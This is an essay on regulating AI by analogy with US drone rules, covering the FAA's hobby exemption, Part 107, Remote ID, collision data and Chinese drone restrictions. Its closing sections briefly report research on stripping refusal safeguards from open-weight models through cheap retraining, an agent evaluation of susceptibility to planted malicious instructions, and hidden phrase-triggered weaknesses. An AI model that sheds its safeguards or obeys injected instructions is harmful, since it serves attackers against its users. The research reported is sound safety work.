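Sacks would rather rely on product liability and market pressure. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe is also strengthening liability and will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. But lawsuits also weigh more heavily on small firms, because a judgment that a trillion-dollar company would survive can bankrupt a start-up. Light aircraft manufacturers asked Congress to protect them from lawsuits as well as from the FAA.

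Sacks has a stronger point about cooperation between the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for pacing the frontier, and Sacks accuses companies that want antitrust law suspended for this purpose of wanting it "so you can form a cartel". A shared limit on capability would work against entrenchment by letting weaker developers catch up, but it would also stop them from overtaking the leaders with a better model, so the leaders would keep their customers. If a government set the limit publicly, the companies would not need a private agreement.

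### What evidence would settle it

Counting new companies would take too long to show whether licensing keeps them out, because even a decade's count could not settle the question confidently. Suppose that, without licensing, three newcomers would reach the frontier per decade on average, and that licensing would halve that number. By chance, three or more would still arrive in about 19% of decades with licensing, and one or none in about 20% of decades without it.

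Data on costs and delays would show sooner whether licensing protects the largest developers. Regulators could publish how long each application took, how much of that time the applicant spent waiting for officials, and whether the applicant already had an approved model. Developers could report their compliance spending in a standard form, as a share of their research budgets. Europe already applies its strictest duties from 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, which allows a comparison. If companies there cluster just below that threshold, or release models in America that they withhold from Europe, the rules are changing their behaviour. The most useful figure would be the difference in waiting time between a newcomer's first model and an incumbent's update, because this gap is the clearest way aircraft certification favours Boeing and Airbus.

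## What happened when aviation regulators met cheap drones

Approving each design works best when a few companies make a product and trained people operate it. Open-weight models meet neither condition, because anyone can download one, change it and run it. Small drones had some of the same features in the 2010s, when hobbyists began buying them, building their own and updating the software at home. The FAA stopped trying to approve most designs and regulated drones in other ways, but the results are hard to measure.

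### The hobby exemption of 2012

In 2012, Congress told the FAA to bring drones safely into American airspace by September 2015. The same law barred the agency from making any rule about a model aircraft flown purely for fun, as long as the owner followed a hobby organisation's safety guidelines and did not interfere with other aircraft. This suited the hobby at a time when many owners belonged to clubs and flew at fixed fields. In January 2013, the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone whose software kept it steady for beginners, and the hobby soon spread far beyond the clubs.

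Commercial users had the opposite problem. Their drones counted as aircraft, so they needed an airworthiness approval that no small drone had. The 2012 law allowed exemptions case by case, and the FAA granted the first in September 2014 to film companies. The total later passed 1,000, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Authorizes More Than 1,000 UAS To Fly in U.S. Airspace*. The agency still required a conventional pilot's licence, even for photographing houses with a two-pound drone.

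In December 2015, the FAA required owners of drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds, including hobbyists, to register online. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. In May 2017, a federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that the 2012 law prohibited applying the rule to hobbyists, however sensible registration might be. Congress restored the rule that December. In 2018 it repealed the exemption and set conditions for hobbyists instead, including a safety test.

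### Rules without a type certificate

Since August 2016, most commercial drone flights have come under Part 107, the FAA's rule for drones under 55 pounds. It requires neither a type certificate nor an airworthiness certificate. The pilot passes a knowledge test, inspects the drone, keeps it in sight and generally stays below 400 feet and 100 miles per hour. Flights near busy airports need permission. The FAA divides the airspace there into a grid with a height limit for each square, and software can approve requests below the limit almost immediately. Since 2021, the rule has also allowed flights at night, and flights over people under conditions that depend partly on how badly the drone could injure someone.

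| Drone and use | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 0.55 pounds or less, for fun | Free online safety test |
| Over 0.55 and under 55 pounds, for fun | Safety test, registration of the owner, and Remote ID (a broadcast identity signal) or an approved flying field |
| Under 55 pounds, for work | Certified remote pilot, registration of each drone, Remote ID |
| 55 pounds or more, for work | Usually an individual exemption and a tail number |

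The FAA kept certification for some drones and operators. It has certified the designs of some delivery drones, and by 2025 it had certified seven drone operators under the rules for charter airlines. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls the agency's method "crawl-walk-run" because it allowed small operations first and used their data to decide what to permit next.

In an opinion piece in Commercial UAV News, a pilot argues that approving every change to a drone would not have worked. He compares drones to flying computers that improve mainly through software updates. Under the system for modifying airliners, an owner might need a supplemental type certificate for each new version of the software on a 250-gram drone. But he was also uneasy about how little the new system required of him. In 2016 he became a certified drone pilot after a few hours of reading and a short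 computer test, although he had never touched a drone. Pilots with a conventional licence can take this online route, while other applicants sit a supervised exam, and neither group has to show that it can fly a drone.

The largest remaining gap concerns flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as long-distance deliveries, which still need individual permission. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow them routinely. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met industry standards accepted by the FAA, much as makers of light-sport aircraft do. The law gave the agency 16 months to finish the rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due on 7 December.

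The proposal would also require aeroplanes and helicopters that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

### A digital licence plate

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium usually cannot see who is flying it. The FAA addressed this with Remote ID, a signal that gives the drone's identity, position and speed, and the position of the operator or the take-off point. Nearby phones and other receivers can pick it up, but only the authorities can match the identity to an owner's name. Owners can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a separate module to an older one, or fly without it at an approved field.

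The original proposal, published in December 2019, would also have required drones to send the data over the internet so that officials could follow flights from a distance. The FAA dropped this requirement after objections and technical difficulties. The final rule came out in January 2021 and applied to operators from September 2023. Days before that deadline, the agency said it might not penalise violations until March 2024, because modules were scarce and it had not processed many of the applications for flying fields.

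Three months after enforcement began, GAO's *Drones* (2024) reported that local police forces knew little about the drone identification system. An officer who picked up a drone's signal had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's name. The FAA had 25 such agents nationwide, who also worked on drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, but most drone flights last less than 35 minutes.

The FAA has since fixed part of the problem. GAO notes that by January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets the Department of Homeland Security look up registrations directly, and that in March it showed police how to use an application to view them. But two of GAO's four recommendations were still open in its latest update. Homeland Security had not finished its own application, which it had expected to complete by August 2025. The FAA was relying on Part 108 to provide live data over a network,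 a feature it had dropped in 2021.

Even an officer who finds a dangerous drone may not be allowed to stop it. A drone is legally an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Jamming its radio is also generally illegal. For years only a few federal agencies had the power to disable drones, and GAO recommended that Congress consider changing the law for airports. In December 2025, Congress extended the power to trained state and local police.

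### Registered drones, sightings and collisions

The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registered drones as of November 2025. That total adds commercial drones to hobbyist owners, since a commercial registration covers one drone and a hobbyist's covers all the drones they own. There were 493,396 certified remote pilots by the end of the year.

The FAA has only a rough estimate of how many drones hobbyists fly. In its 2026 forecast, it estimated that the active fleet was 1.55 million in 2025, but could have been as small as 0.41 million or as large as 1.93 million. These figures exclude the tiny drones that hobbyists don't have to register. Using import records, the agency estimates that there are another 885,000 of those.

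The number of reported drone sightings near airports has not grown dramatically. In *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, Magill (2026) counts 601 from April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous three months. But sightings rise every summer, and there were 617 in the same months of 2025. The FAA received 382 reports in the last quarter of 2019 and 304 in the last quarter of 2025.

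A reported sighting may not involve a drone. In June 2026, a United Airlines crew reported a drone near Newark, but investigators found no evidence of one there. That same month, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the approach to Kennedy airport, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. Pilots must also miss many real drones, because they are small and often hover, so the reports could overstate or understate the danger.

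Collisions leave better evidence. In September 2017, a drone hit an army helicopter near New York. The helicopter landed safely, and investigators found part of the drone's motor in it. They traced the part's serial number through DJI's sales records to the owner, who had been flying the drone far out of his sight and had not known about the collision. In December 2023, a drone struck a sightseeing helicopter at Daytona Beach, Florida, causing about $60,000 of damage. In January 2025, another made a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Nobody died, but each pilot had to land a damaged aircraft.

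### What nobody measures

Airlines report their flights, so ICAO can publish accidents per million departures. Most drone pilots do not have to report theirs, so the FAA relies on a survey. In 2025, hobbyists with one or two registered drones reported an average of 45 flights a year, and those with more drones reported 75. If these answers were typical, the 323,079 registered hobbyists made about 15 million flights. But fewer than a quarter of them replied, and keen flyers were probably more likely to answer. Unregistered owners did not receive the survey.

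Remote ID was supposed to help with this. By April 2025, more than a year after enforcement began, only 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of hobbyists' registrations listed Remote ID equipment, according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA. Some of the other owners may have equipment they have not listed, or may fly only at approved fields, but an unknown number are breaking the rule.

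ASSURE's receivers recorded 6,037 flights with altitude data by drones that were broadcasting. About 22% of these flights went above 400 feet, and 13% reached 500 feet or more, where conventional aircraft routinely fly. A follow-up study used 166 receivers in 64 places. According to the trade news site DroneXL (2026), 58% of the flights the study detected in gridded airspace near airports exceeded the local height limit, though some of those pilots may have had special permission. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* reports that most flights were low, slow and close to the operator, which limits the risk, and that the data had quality problems.

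All of these figures leave out drones that broadcast nothing, whose owners may be the least careful. Radar placed beside the same receivers could be used to estimate their share of all drones. Without that estimate, the FAA cannot tell whether Remote ID has made flying safer or only made law-abiding owners easier to find.

Penalties have been rare compared with the apparent number of violations. The FAA announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, and took action against the licences of eight remote pilots in 2025. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* reports that the agency tightened its policy in January 2026 to require legal action for every drone violation, with fines of up to $75,000 each. It's too early to know whether this has changed how people fly.

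### Restrictions on Chinese drones

The ASSURE follow-up found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones its receivers detected. Skydio, a leading American maker, made just over 1%. The receivers miss drones without Remote ID, which probably inflates DJI's share, but estimates from sales are also high, at 76% to 90%.

American officials worry that Chinese drones could send sensitive images to China or that someone could take control of them remotely. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve any new radio device, stopped approving new foreign-made drones. Drones it had already approved stayed legal to fly.

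Imports had already fallen sharply before the ban. The FAA estimates that the United States imported 155,000 drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds in 2024. Its forecast gives conflicting totals for 2025, but its country-by-country table adds up to about 42,000, a fall of more than 70%. Tariffs, customs checks and weaker demand probably explain most of the drop. The average declared value of an imported drone of any size rose from about $1,800 to $4,600.

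Separate restrictions on Chinese equipment have limited public agencies' use of drones. Oregon's aviation department surveyed 25 state transport departments and found 467 drones grounded or restricted, including Wisconsin's entire fleet. DroneXL, which opposes the FCC's ban, argues that the government acted without the security audit Congress had asked for and before American makers could replace DJI. It concedes that figures on how people fly do not resolve concerns about where the data goes. The restrictions may also take a long time to end dependence on Chinese equipment because, according to the FAA, most American drone makers still rely on Chinese batteries, motors and circuit boards.

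### How far open-weight models resemble drones

The FAA, GAO and ASSURE documents concern only drones, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. Drones and AI are most alike in how hard it is to identify users. A developer can see customers' accounts and conversations when it runs a model on its own computers, but not when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, is usually added by the program that runs the model. People who run the model themselves can switch that off, so a watermark is not a reliable equivalent of Remote ID.

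Regulators could also find some users of very large models through cloud companies. These models need several expensive chips, so most people who run them rent computing power from a company that knows who is paying. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule would not apply to someone running a smaller model on a laptop, just as the FAA's registry does not cover hobbyists' smallest drones.

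Owners can also remove built-in safeguards. The Remote ID rule requires manufacturers to make the equipment difficult to tamper with, and a drone with built-in Remote ID must refuse to take off if the equipment fails its self-test. A person who builds a drone from parts can ignore these requirements. Manufacturers can remove safeguards too. For years, DJI's software blocked flights near many airports, although no American law required it. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of the blocks with warnings. The ASSURE researchers think this change could lead to more flights into protected airspace.

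Removing a safeguard from an open-weight model is often easier than rebuilding a drone. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's largest Llama 2 model, which then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in one set of tests. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported a protection that was harder to undo. They filtered material about biological weapons out of a small model's training data, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier protections had. Filtering limits what the model knows, but the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its instructions.

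### Chinese models and American users

The United States also depends on China for open-weight models, though less completely than for drones. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face estimated in 2025 that Chinese developers' new models received 17% of downloads worldwide over the previous year, slightly more than American developers' 16%. Downloads don't measure use, but large American companies do rely on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

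The security concerns differ somewhat from those about drones, because a model running on an American company's own computers does not need to send anything to China. But it might contain a hidden weakness or be easy to manipulate. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A buyer can test for this problem, but a deliberately hidden weakness might appear only in response to a particular phrase.

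An import ban on Chinese AI models would also work differently from one on Chinese drones. Drone users need batteries, spare parts and replacements, so stopping supplies hurts them within a few years. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model such as Qwen can run it indefinitely and would lose only future versions. A ban would therefore cause less disruption, but it would also do less to remove models already in use. American companies can retrain a Chinese model and sell it under their own brand, much as American drone makers assemble Chinese components, and a customer may not know where the original came from.

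### Rules that arrive after mass adoption

Drone regulation repeatedly came late. The FAA began registering hobbyists almost three years after the Phantom went on sale and enforcing Remote ID more than eleven years after. The 2012 exemption caused part of the delay, because it was written for the users of that time and could not be adapted as they changed. AI lawmakers who want to protect open-weight developers could write a similar exemption. The EU's AI Act reduces this danger by excusing open models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk.

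Rules for new drones still work when they come late, because drones wear out. The FAA's survey suggests that a drone lasts about three years on average. If a third of the fleet disappears each year, only about 13% of the drones flying when a rule takes effect will remain after five years. AI model files do not wear out, so although people will usually replace an old model with a better one, a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can keep a copy for as long as it is useful.

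### Place, weight and a factory

A drone has a physical location, so the FAA can prohibit flights near a runway and police can look for the pilot. Rules based on location do little to govern an AI model, because its user, the computer running it and the victim may all be in different countries.

Weight and speed also limit the harm a drone can do by hitting something. In February 2024, a 249-gram DJI drone flew into an office tower in Indianapolis and fell, hitting the ground at about 66 miles per hour with about 108 joules of energy. A 55-pound drone at 100 miles per hour has about 25,000 joules, roughly as much as a small car at 16 miles per hour. A regulator can therefore estimate the harm from an ordinary crash without testing each design. That estimate is too low if the drone carries explosives or hits an airliner's engine, so the rules also cover where drones fly and what they carry.

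A model's parameter count and the computation used to train it are much weaker evidence of danger than a drone's weight. The nearest equivalent to weighing a drone is testing a model's abilities before publication. A regulator could leave weak models alone and require closer examination of strong ones, as the FAA does with drones of 55 pounds or more. But an open-weight model may become more capable when connected to new software, while a drone does not become heavier, so the regulator would need to leave a margin for later gains in ability.

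Finally, commercial drones come from factories, so officials can stop a shipment at the border, trace a motor by its serial number or require the manufacturer to install Remote ID. A model with 70 billion parameters in the usual format takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a fast home connection can download in about 19 minutes. Every recipient can then make more copies without a manufacturer, a shipment or a serial number. The FAA could require Remote ID after millions of people had bought drones, but if a developer publishes an open-weight model without a safeguard, every copy will lack it unless the copy's owner chooses to add it.
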